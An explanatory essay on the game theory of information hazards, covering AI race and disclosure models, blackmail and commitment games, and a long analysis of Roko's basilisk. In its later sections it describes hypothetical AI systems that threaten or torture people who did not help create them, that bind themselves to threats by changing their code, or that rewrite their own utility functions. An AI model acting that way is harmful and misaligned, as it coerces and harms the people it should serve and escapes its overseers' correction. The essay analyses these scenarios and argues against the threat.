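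In a real race, a competitor may instead exaggerate its progress. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States believed it was behind and hurried to build intercontinental missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the Soviet program might have prevented that race, since a competitor that knows it is well ahead can take the time to be careful.

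A rival may also care less about what a state can do than about how it will use a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is gaining a decisive military advantage from AI and privately knows whether it would use that advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. The other state doesn't know and may start a preventive war. A state that would show restraint wants to prove it, but can't do so by accurately reporting its capability, because an aggressive state could make the same report. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Proof of a lead would do little to calm a rival in that game.

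### Races with no finish line

In the 2013 model, one side wins the race, and its precautions alone determine how safe the technology is. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, for example because both sides carry out dangerous tests. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. With unknown capabilities, no luck, μ = e = 1 and both sides' precautions counting equally, safety falls from ½ to ¼ and the risk rises from 50% to 75%.

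*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption of a single winner and studies two firms that both earn profits until a disaster happens. Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of AI safety research, rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

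A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the danger above the threshold is a fixed λ per period, two cutoffs determine whether the firms can hold back:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium keeps both firms level with the threshold forever. Either of them could do better by racing, whatever the other did.
- If λ is between this and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
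- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and always racing is not, at least among strategies that depend only on current capabilities and safety.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Now suppose that each firm develops its models internally and rivals see them only after a lag. At intermediate levels of danger, a firm holds back because a rival that caught it cheating would start racing. A long lag weakens this threat, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If the firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per period and λ is 0.9, keeping pace is an equilibrium if the lag is at most 0.61 periods. When the danger is smaller, with λ at 0.6, the limit is 0.09 periods, so disclosure has to be much faster to sustain the equilibrium.

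Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model. They give the example of an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI systems, working inside the company.

The apparent contradiction with the 2013 paper comes from a difference in what the players learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about a capability that nobody can change, and then choose their level of safety once. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond. This kind of disclosure supports cooperation, much as an uncertain last round does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

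Even here, more transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms race until they choose to stop permanently, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If this information arrives slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster occurs. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop.

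In one numerical example, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, two rational firms can still stop together in equilibrium, because waiting for confirmation would mean racing for too long. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, waiting adds little enough risk that each firm would rather see the other stop first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the delay is below 0.56 periods, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, although a large one would help.

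*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. In the model, technological uncertainty makes a small lead less likely to win, as low decisiveness does. The paper argues that self-interest could push countries toward a moratorium.

### The price of safety

In the 2013 model, a unit of safety always takes one unit off a team's score. If better research halved this penalty, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, because capability would count for twice as much relative to safety. With e = 1, going from μ = 1 to μ = 2 lowers the risk from 50% to zero if capabilities are unknown, from 67% to 33% if they are private, and from 67% to 42% if they are public. Private and public knowledge therefore carry the same risk at μ = 1, but at μ = 2 disclosure adds about 9 percentage points.

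*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country cuts its effort on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the minimum. This result holds only if alignment work slows the growth of capability, so it would not apply to any precaution that also made a system more useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the rate at which safety improves as given and the same for both players, so neither can choose to invest more in safety.

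*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely. More teams also increase the risk in the 2013 model when μ = e = 1. With five teams instead of two, the risk rises to 80% if capabilities are unknown and 83% if they are private or public.

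Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

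## Threats that work only on people who hear them

People make threats to change what others do, so a threat is useless against someone who never learns of it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) observed that a kidnapper who can't reach his victim's friends or relatives can't expect a ransom. Hearing a threat can therefore leave a person worse off even if what it says is true.

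Bostrom illustrates a commitment hazard with blackmail as well as with the blindfolded driver. A target who doesn't realize that anyone knows her secret will certainly not pay to keep it quiet. Once she finds out, she can pay, and the blackmailer knows that she can, so she loses the kind of advantage the driver gets from his blindfold.

### A blackmail game

Suppose a blackmailer demands a payment of 4 from a target. If she refuses, he can punish her, which lowers her payoff by 10 and his by 1.

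| What happens | Target's payoff | Blackmailer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −4 | 4 |
| She refuses and he does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and he punishes her | −10 | −1 |

Without a commitment, backward induction leads to no payment and no punishment. If the target refuses to pay, the threatener gets −1 from punishing her and 0 from doing nothing, so he does nothing. She knows this, so she refuses.

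Now suppose he deposits 2 with a third party, who keeps the money if she refuses and he fails to punish her. Punishing her would cost him 1 and backing down would cost him 2, so she expects him to punish her. She prefers losing 4 to losing 10, so she pays him 4, and he never has to carry out the threat. A deposit of less than 1 would not work, because he would rather lose it than punish her.

She may be able to undo this commitment by paying the third party to release the blackmailer. The third party gets nothing if the blackmailer carries out his threat, so even a small payment could be enough. Schelling makes the same point about a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

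The blackmailer can stake his reputation instead. Suppose he threatens 100 people one after another, and each sees what happened to the others. Punishing someone who refuses lowers his payoff by 1, but he gains 4 if it persuades even one more person to pay. If everyone knows who the last target is, though, he has no reason to punish that person and, by backward induction, no reason to punish anyone earlier, so the threat fails. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

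A single target who faces many blackmailers also has a reputation to protect. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares her to a government that does not negotiate with terrorists. If paying one blackmailer 4 would attract two more with the same demand, she would pay 12 in total, so she does better to refuse the first and lose 10. The same is true if one blackmailer keeps coming back, so he may need to make a credible promise to stop.

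A threat can work even if the punishment is uncertain. The target pays if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 40%. A blackmailer could therefore threaten to take a step with only a 50% chance of leading to punishment, which lowers his own expected payoff by only 0.5. Bostrom gives the example of a country that couldn't credibly threaten a nuclear attack but could threaten to start skirmishes that might escalate into one. This threat depends on uncertainty and would no longer work if both sides learned that the skirmishes would not escalate.

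### Staying out of reach

The blackmailer also has to decide whether to commit himself in the first place. If he binds himself to punish a target who never hears the threat, she doesn't pay and he loses 1. If he can see that she is out of reach, he leaves her alone. He also leaves her alone if he knows that she always refuses. If she refuses with probability r, making the threat is worth this much to him:

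4(1 − r) − r = 4 − 5r

He therefore makes the threat only if he thinks there is less than an 80% chance that she will refuse.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes people who deliberately avoid receiving messages. Children avoid a parent's warning glance because a parent who knows they saw it has to punish them if they disobey. Soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and ignore jeers, so that the rioters can see no message is getting through.

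In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, a woman exposes herself to a threat by pleading with Angelo for her condemned brother's life. Angelo is attracted to her and threatens to torture her brother unless she sleeps with him. He had no reason to torture her brother until he met someone the threat might sway, so she would have been safer if she had never identified herself.

The target of blackmail has to be out of reach before the blackmailer commits to the threat. Schelling writes that being out of town does not help if the sender is already bound to carry out the threat when the messenger arrives.

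A target is also protected if she can't comply or can't prove that she has. A secret ballot prevents voters from showing how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening them over their votes. A law against paying blackmail can also protect the target. If she were certain to be fined 7 for paying, paying would cost her 11 in total, so she would refuse and the blackmailer would have no reason to threaten her. According to unofficial reports from the Korean War, the US Treasury knowingly froze some non-Communist assets along with Communist Chinese ones. This protected the non-Communist owners from extortion through threats against their relatives in China.

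Some evidence suggests that people understand the value of ignorance. In the experiments in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, pairs of participants played one of two possible games, and each chose whether to learn for free which one it was. Their partners were told about this choice before the game began. The participants recognized that turning down the information could change how their partners played. Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study the problem this creates for someone who wants to influence players by controlling what they learn, since the players can publicly refuse the information.

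### Ignorance that the blackmailer cannot see

Ignorance protects the target only if the blackmailer knows about it. Suppose he faces many targets, can't tell which of them have heard the threat, and has to bind himself to punish everyone who doesn't pay. If a share q of them hear it, and all of those people pay, his average payoff per target is:

4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1

This is positive if more than a fifth of the targets hear the threat. If 30 of 100 targets hear it, he collects 120 and loses 70 by punishing the rest, for a payoff of 50. Each of the 30 loses 4, and each of the other 70 loses 10.

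Telling someone about the threat can do harm if the blackmailer has not yet committed to carrying it out. If he knows that only 20 of the 100 targets will hear it, he gains nothing by committing. If he knows that 21 will hear it, he gains 5 by committing, and the targets lose 874 in total. Once he has committed, telling another target helps her, because she can pay 4 instead of losing 10.

The blackmailer would prefer to exempt people who haven't heard the threat, because punishing each of them lowers his payoff by 1 and doesn't make anyone pay. If he can identify them, the threat is worth making even if only one person hears it. People who haven't heard the threat are then safe, and anyone who spreads it makes each new listener worse off by 4. Roko's basilisk has this kind of exemption because it threatens only people who knew that the future AI could exist.

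Exempting people who haven't heard the threat gives those who have heard it a reason to pretend they haven't. Schelling describes a motorist who avoids looking at a policeman directing traffic and then takes a right of way he doesn't deserve. The policeman may think he is just stupid and let him go. If the blackmailer punishes only people he can prove have heard the threat, a target who has heard it pays only if she thinks he has more than a 40% chance of proving it.

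### Racing to commit

The target can make commitments too. If she visibly commits to refusing before the blackmailer commits to his threat, he leaves her alone. If he commits first and she finds out, she pays, so each wants to commit first.

Schelling imagines a culture in which any offer made with the words "cross my heart" is binding. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If he is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or lose the sale. If the seller is the first to say "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer has to accept that. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Then there is no sale, although both would have accepted many other prices.

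In the blackmail game, if both sides commit themselves without knowing what the other has done, the victim gets −10 and the blackmailer gets −1. Suppose she expects him to make the threat unless he learns of her commitment in time, and she puts the chance that he learns of it in time at x. Committing then gives her an expected payoff of −10(1 − x), while waiting and paying gives her −4, so she should commit only if x is above 60%. The blackmailer has less to lose, so he makes the threat unless he thinks there is more than an 80% chance that she has already committed.

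Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems might get into commitment races. He considers agents that choose solely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, so an agent can gain by committing before it thinks about what others have done.

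One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they are under pressure to commit early, before they have thought enough. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI might bind itself simply by changing its code, and might care less about its reputation than people do. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

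Being better at predicting others can be a disadvantage in these races. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that if an AI can predict people perfectly but they can't see how it works, the people have the advantage, because the AI can verify their commitments but they can't verify the AI's. An agent might try to avoid this problem by not modeling its opponent until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this idea, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

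### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has suggested a way to make excessive demands unprofitable without refusing them all. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), he considers two people who can share $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepted anything, a proposer who predicted this would demand almost everything. If she rejected anything less than $5, she would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thought that $4.99 was fair. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept a demand for d dollars, where d is more than 5, with this probability:

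(5/d)^1.01

She therefore accepts a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then gets just under $5 on average, so he gains nothing by asking for more than his fair share. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which discusses the same rule, adds that she shouldn't reduce his expected gain to zero, because the unfair demand could be an honest mistake.

The next table compares this rule with one set of experimental results that Yudkowsky cites.

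| Proposer demands | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punished large demands much more heavily than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests this could make sense if some other people accept low offers too readily, since a proposer might otherwise make large demands in the hope of meeting one of them. People are much more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more.

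The rule works only if the proposer knows about it before he makes his demand. If he has already bound himself to ask for $6, the responder gets an average of $3.33 by following the rule and $4 by accepting. Yudkowsky assumes both sides can predict each other's decision procedures, and he acknowledges nobody has formally derived the solution from basic principles. The commitment race could also restart one step earlier, with a proposer who binds himself before he looks at the responder's policy.

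The two sides also need similar ideas of what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullying but define it by different bargaining formulas. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If they are dividing 10 units and one of them can use at most 6, the Nash solution gives each 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3.75 to the one with the limit and 6.25 to the other. If each punishes any demand above what it thinks is fair, they end up fighting.

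Randomized refusal would do less damage. A system that thought 5 was fair would accept a demand for 6.25 almost 80% of the time, and the two would lose the whole 10 the rest of the time. Yudkowsky accepts some of this waste in order to remove the incentive to make unfair demands.

The target should refuse much more often in the blackmail game because the blackmailer creates nothing to share. If she considers the blackmailer's fair share to be zero, she can pay at most 20% of the time without making the threat profitable. If she paid 19% of the time, his expected payoff from threatening her would be −0.05. This policy can deter him only if he knows about it before he commits to the threat, because after that she does better by paying.

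### Threats, warnings and offers

Anyone who uses different rules for blackmail and bargaining must be able to tell a threat from an offer. *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes them by comparing each outcome with the default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made the threat. In extortion, the extorter does best if the victim surrenders, but the victim would have preferred the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. The blackmail game meets these conditions if the default is a payoff of 0 for each side.

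A trader who walks away leaves the other person no worse off than if she had never heard of the deal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only possible buyer. If the owner insists on $7,900, the buyer can refuse and lose nothing. Someone who refuses a blackmailer, however, may end up much worse off than if she had never heard from him.

Schelling also separates threats that need a commitment from statements that tell people what the speaker already has reason to do. Suppose punishing the target would add 1 to the blackmailer's payoff instead of taking 1 away. He would then punish her for not paying whether or not she had heard from him, so his message would be a useful warning that let her pay and lose 4 instead of 10.

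Threats are tempting partly because the people who make them give up so little when they work. To get the target to give up 4 with an offer instead, the blackmailer would have to pay her more than 4 and would take a loss. *Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, makes a similar point about the Cold War. The United States could have promised the Soviet Union aid for every year it did not attack Western Europe, but the United States would have had to keep paying, and the aid might have strengthened the Soviet Union.

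An offer can occasionally hurt the person who receives it. In one of Schelling's games, a player promises to pay his opponent 2 if a particular outcome occurs. The promise gives her a reason to make the choice he wants after he moves, so he can safely make a move he would otherwise have avoided. His payoff rises from 1 to 8 and hers falls from 10 to 3, so she would have been better off if he had been unable to make the promise.

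People can also disagree about the default. Suppose a man has let his neighbor use his driveway for years, and using it is worth 10 to her. He now asks her for 4 and says he will put up a gate, which would cost him 1, if she refuses. If the default is that she keeps using the driveway for free, the payoffs are the same as in the blackmail game, and she has reason to refuse. If the default is a closed driveway, his proposal makes her better off by 6 and him by 5. If he thinks he is making an offer and she thinks he is making a threat, each could commit in good faith to a position that the other won't accept.

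## Roko's basilisk as a game

Roko's basilisk is a threat that spares people who haven't heard it. The threatener doesn't exist yet, so it can't send a message or lodge a deposit. The threat is therefore acausal, meaning that it works, if at all, through the target's prediction of the threatener, without causal contact between them.

### What Roko wrote

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published a post about the pressures on people who give to good causes. Some readers were donors to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped for a superintelligence built to act on humanity's values. Yudkowsky called this goal coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

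Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed to punishing "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. (Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki critical of LessWrong, adds that more than 150,000 people die every day and that a benevolent AI could save many of them if it existed sooner.

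In Roko's scenario, people who ignored the problem would be safe and enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would face a living hell. According to LessWrong's article on the affair, he thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they were more likely to work out how it would behave. He called this unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice that utilitarian reasoning produces.

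Roko also proposed a way to escape the threat. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality. Roko thought that if she had firmly committed to donating any winnings, she would have kept her side of the bargain for the price of a ticket.

Roko concluded that nobody should build this particular AI, though he did not object to every superintelligence. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute instead of donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes this exchange, in which he asks for the AI's proposed goals to be replaced with ones that can't lead to such threats.

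Another commenter compared the idea to the "basilisk" in a 1988 story by David Langford, an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011.

### How later versions differ

Popular versions usually leave out Roko's conclusion. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a choice between helping the AI, which guarantees that humans become obsolete, and risking eternal punishment. The critical wiki treats the argument as a reason to give money to AI projects. "A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk" replies that nobody has given an example of anyone using it that way. "If we build this AI, it will torture people who didn't help" can be a reason either to help or not to build the AI.

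In Roko's original version, the AI targeted people who already knew about existential risks, in order to get their money. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), it instead punishes people who did not actively work to create it.

### The premises

In any of these versions, the threat gives someone a reason to help only if seven things are true:

- A superintelligence of this kind will exist.
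- It serves its goals better if it comes into existence sooner, or with more certainty.
- It can tell who knew about it and did not help.
- People can predict it well enough for its future behavior to influence what they do now.
- It will carry out the punishment.
- People who expect punishment will comply instead of refusing.
- No rival threat cancels this one out.

If the seven premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.8%. They are not independent, and some are much weaker than others.

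### Solving the game

Suppose helping costs a person 10, and there is a 5% chance that the AI will exist whatever she does. If it does exist, these are the payoffs:

| What happens | Person's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10 | 20 |
| She refuses and it leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and it punishes her | −1,000 | −1 |

If the AI never exists, she gets −10 for helping and 0 for refusing.

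Let c be the cost of helping, p the probability that the AI exists, r the probability that it punishes a person who refused, and H the harm to her. Refusing costs her prH on average, so helping pays only if:

prH > c

With these numbers, prH is 50r. She should therefore help only if she thinks the AI is more than 20% likely to punish her.

Backward induction starts with the AI's decision. By then the person has either helped or not, and nothing the AI does can change that. Punishing her gives the AI −1 and leaving her alone gives it 0, so it leaves her alone. Therefore r is zero, and she refuses to help.

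The game has another equilibrium, in which she helps because the AI plans to punish anyone who refuses. Her expected payoff from refusing would be −50, and the AI never has to carry out its plan. But this equilibrium depends on an empty threat, like the outsider's in the lock game. It also requires her to comply, and one commenter in a discussion titled *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thinks nobody has changed their investment in AI because of the argument. If so, the AI would find many people who had refused, and it would lose 1 for each of them it punished.

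Unlike the blackmailer, the AI can't lodge a deposit before the person decides, and once it exists, it no longer needs anyone's help to be created. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted", but he needed to explain how it could do so before people decided whether to help. Some theories of choice answer this by treating the AI's decision as correlated with people's predictions of it.

Roko's AI also has an unusually strong reason not to punish anyone, because it is supposed to care about people. If it counted the person's suffering as its own loss, its payoff from punishing her would be −1,001 instead of −1. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortured and blackmailed people could count as friendly.

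### Whether to tell her

The game can also include an earlier move, in which a friend who knows the argument decides whether to tell her about it. In this version, the AI punishes only people who have heard the argument. If the friend says nothing, she doesn't help and isn't punished, so she gets 0 whatever r is. If he tells her, she either helps or risks punishment, whichever is less bad for her.

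| Chance that the AI punishes refusal | Average loss from refusing | Her best choice | Loss from hearing the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | Refuse | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | Either | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | Help | 10 |

Telling her therefore does harm through the threat only if r is above zero. If backward induction correctly predicts what the AI will do, the threat is empty, so the argument isn't an information hazard of this kind.

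She can still suffer from hearing the argument. If she wrongly thinks r is 50%, she loses 10 by helping, although the AI would never have punished her. This harm fits Bostrom's definition poorly because it comes from a false belief. The argument can also frighten people. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had already had terrible nightmares about such an AI. Both harms would occur even if no superintelligence ever existed.

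Her friend may not be sure that r is zero. Suppose they both think there is a 2% chance that the AI would certainly punish her and a 98% chance that it never would. She then loses 1 on average if he tells her, so he needs some benefit to offset that loss. Roko wanted to change the AI's design. If 100 people already knew of the threat and r were 50%, they would lose 1,000 in total by helping. A designer who could remove the danger would lose at most 10 by being told. This would justify warning the designers privately, but not publishing a post that anyone could read.

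Whether a listener is at risk also depends on what they have heard. Roko's threat covered everyone who knew about existential risks, so many of his readers were targets before they read the post. But the AI, like the blackmailer, would do better to exempt anyone who had never considered the threat.

### Identifying and predicting each other

Because the AI might arrive long after she is dead, many versions have it punish a simulation of her. The critical wiki objects that an accurate simulation would require an enormous amount of data that no longer existed. Donation records and old forum posts might still show that she knew about the AI and gave little, but they would contain much less information than a copy of her mind.

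She also has to care what happens to the copy. Some people think an accurate simulation of them would be them, so its suffering would be theirs. If she gave its suffering 1% of the weight she gives her own, H would be 10. Even if the AI were certain to punish refusal, her expected loss would be only 0.5, so she would refuse. This objection doesn't apply if she might still be alive when the AI arrives.

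People would also have to predict the AI. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for people anxious about the argument, says that a person would need a vastly larger brain to make a specific deal with an AI by simulating it, and that vaguely imagining a future AI isn't enough.

A commenter replies that the AI might not need people to understand it so well. Torturing people could be worth the resources if it made others even slightly more likely to cooperate. Suppose 1,000 people know of the threat, and punishing those who refuse would persuade 5% of them to help. If the AI gained 20 units of value from each helper and lost 1 unit for each person it punished, it would gain 1,000 from the 50 who helped and lose 950 by punishing the rest. It would come out 50 units ahead even though 95% of people refused.

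But the AI gains from this policy only if people would have behaved differently toward an AI that was going to spare them. If they know too little about the AI to tell whether it will punish or only seems likely to, the same 50 people help either way, and the AI gets 1,000 without punishing anyone. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, writing that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to be believed without having to carry out its threat.

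### The value of one person's help

A benevolent superintelligence could have reason to threaten even a single donor who can hardly affect when it arrives, because it could value a small effect highly. Suppose 10,000 donors together bring its arrival forward by a year, so that each donor's share is about 53 minutes. If the AI could prevent all 150,000 deaths that occur each day, those 53 minutes would save about 5,500 lives.

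The objection that her influence is small is stronger if nobody knows whether it would speed up or delay the AI. Roko's donors were paying to reduce existential risk, which is different from creating an AI quickly. Careful safety work might delay the AI, and the AI might wish they had spent the money on something else.

Helping can also endanger other people. Suppose r is 50% and one person's help raises the chance that the AI exists from 5% to 5.01%. By helping, she gives up 10 to avoid an average loss of 25. But if 1,000 other people know about the AI and refuse to help, her help raises the average loss for each of them by 0.05, which adds up to 50 across the group. Leaving aside any good the AI might do, someone who cared about them as much as herself would refuse to help. This is close to Roko's own conclusion that such an AI would be bad to build.

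### Pascal's wager and rival punishers

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists, because the reward is heaven if God exists and the believer loses only some time and resources if not. Many people have compared Roko's argument to this wager. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, considers how Roko's argument draws on older forms of religious argument. Unlike belief in God, which doesn't affect whether God exists, helping the AI is supposed to make it more likely to exist, so there would be nothing to fear if everyone refused to build it.

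A standard objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. There are many possible AIs too. A second superintelligence might punish people who helped the first, especially if the two projects had been competing for money and staff. If P₁ is the chance that some AI punishes her for refusing and P₂ is the chance that another punishes her for helping, and both would do the same harm, helping pays only if:

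(P₁ − P₂)H > c

For example, if P₁ is 2% and P₂ is zero, she loses 10 by helping but avoids an average loss of 20. If P₂ is 1.2%, she avoids an average loss of only 8, so she should refuse. The second threat can therefore be less likely than the first and still make refusing the better choice.

A defender of the argument can reply that the two threats are not equally plausible. Almost any AI might want people to help create it, while an AI that punishes another AI's helpers needs a more specific motive. More people have also heard of the first threat. But how well known an idea is today is poor evidence of which AI people will eventually build, and any AI that was built could resent those who had worked for its competitors.

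The objection gets weaker as the harm grows. If H is a million, helping is the better choice whenever P₁ exceeds P₂ by more than 0.001 percentage points, and nobody could show that the two are that close, or which is larger. A comment on *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* makes this criticism of all arguments like Pascal's, which depend heavily on the relative sizes of tiny probabilities with little evidence behind them.

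A rival AI could also defeat the threat without punishing anyone. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could cancel the effects of whatever people did in response to real blackmail. A blackmailing AI would then gain nothing from their help.

Others have proposed threatening the AI in return. A commenter in "(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?" describes Rolf Nelson's idea of committing in advance to create thousands of AIs that would simulate the situation and punish any AI that tortured simulated people. Another participant objects that this would mean creating thinking beings to punish them. The counter-threat also has the same weakness as the original threat, because carrying it out would not undo torture that had already happened.

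### Small probabilities of enormous harm

A person may accept the backward induction and still not be certain that the AI would spare her. The greater the harm, the smaller the doubt that would justify helping. If helping costs 10 and there are no rival threats, these are the thresholds:

| Harm from punishment | Chance of punishment above which helping pays |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
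| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

This is Pascal's mugging, a finite version of Pascal's wager. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) attributes the mugging to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and gives an example in which the victim is an AI whose only goal is paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. Even if the AI puts the chance that the threat is real at only one in a trillion, it may calculate that it should comply. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own utility function to avoid having to give in to such threats.

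In a later comment regretting that he had ever encountered these ideas, Roko himself put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. At that probability, a player who loses 10 by helping benefits only if the harm avoided is more than 5,000.

One response is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If nothing counts as worse than −1,000, a chance of punishment below 1% is never enough to justify giving in. But then she has to treat a much worse disaster as no worse than this one. Another response is that her estimate of the probability should fall as the threatened harm grows. If it falls in proportion, multiplying the harm by a million leaves the average loss unchanged. This is plausible for a mugger, who can easily exaggerate his threat, but it isn't obvious that the rule should hold for every danger.

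Treating r as small but positive has a more specific problem. The doubt that remains after backward induction is mostly about the AI's motives, since it might enjoy cruelty, for example. But a cruel AI might also torture the people who had helped it. The person should count only the extra risk she runs by refusing, and the possibility of a cruel AI is little evidence that refusing is riskier than helping.

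### Fear of already being in a simulation

The post "(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?" tries to make the argument without blackmail. Its author imagines asking himself whether to create simulated people who will ask the same question and suffer if they answer no. If he answers no, he might himself be one of the simulated people, created by someone who answered yes.

He argued that considering the question is evidence of this. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers it in the ordinary world, but nearly everyone does in a universe full of such simulations. Considering it therefore multiplies the odds that he is in a simulation by about 10,000, which would raise odds of one in a million to about 1 in 100. He later doubted this because each hypothesis includes exactly one person who is him. Counted that way, considering the question is no evidence about whether he is in a simulation.

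The argument also needs to explain why anyone would run the simulations. The creators might themselves fear that someone above them will punish them if they don't. One commenter points out that even a very long chain of creators could end with someone who has nobody above them. If that person knew this, they would have no reason to punish anyone. If everyone knew where the chain ended, the fear would unravel from that level down, like cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round. If nobody could tell whether there was another level, either the fear or a universal refusal to take part could sustain itself.

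### Supporting a punisher because others might

Another version needs neither simulations nor an unusual decision theory. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* points out that knowing an argument can influence people to act on its conclusion. If enough people feared that others would create a punishing AI, they might all help create it.

People can support a rising dictator because they fear he will punish those who didn't. Suppose 100 people each choose whether to support a man who will take power if at least 50 of them do. Supporting him lowers a person's payoff by 10, and if he wins, he lowers the payoff of everyone who didn't support him by 1,000. If nobody supports him, each person gets 0 and would get −10 by supporting him alone. If everyone supports him, each person gets −10 and would get −1,000 by refusing alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, although all 100 people prefer the first.

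If we ignore the small chance that her own support decides the result, a person should support him if she thinks he is more than 1% likely to win. If everyone thinks the chance is 2%, everyone supports him and he is certain to win. A penalty for supporting him could prevent this. With an immediate fine of 490, each person would support him only if she thought he was more than 50% likely to win.

An AI could take the dictator's place if its builders designed it to punish people who had not helped. It would then value punishing them, so backward induction would not give r = 0. The builders themselves would have made the commitment before others decided whether to help, and they could let everyone inspect the design. People would be responding to what others were visibly doing in the present, so they could have ordinary causal reasons to join.

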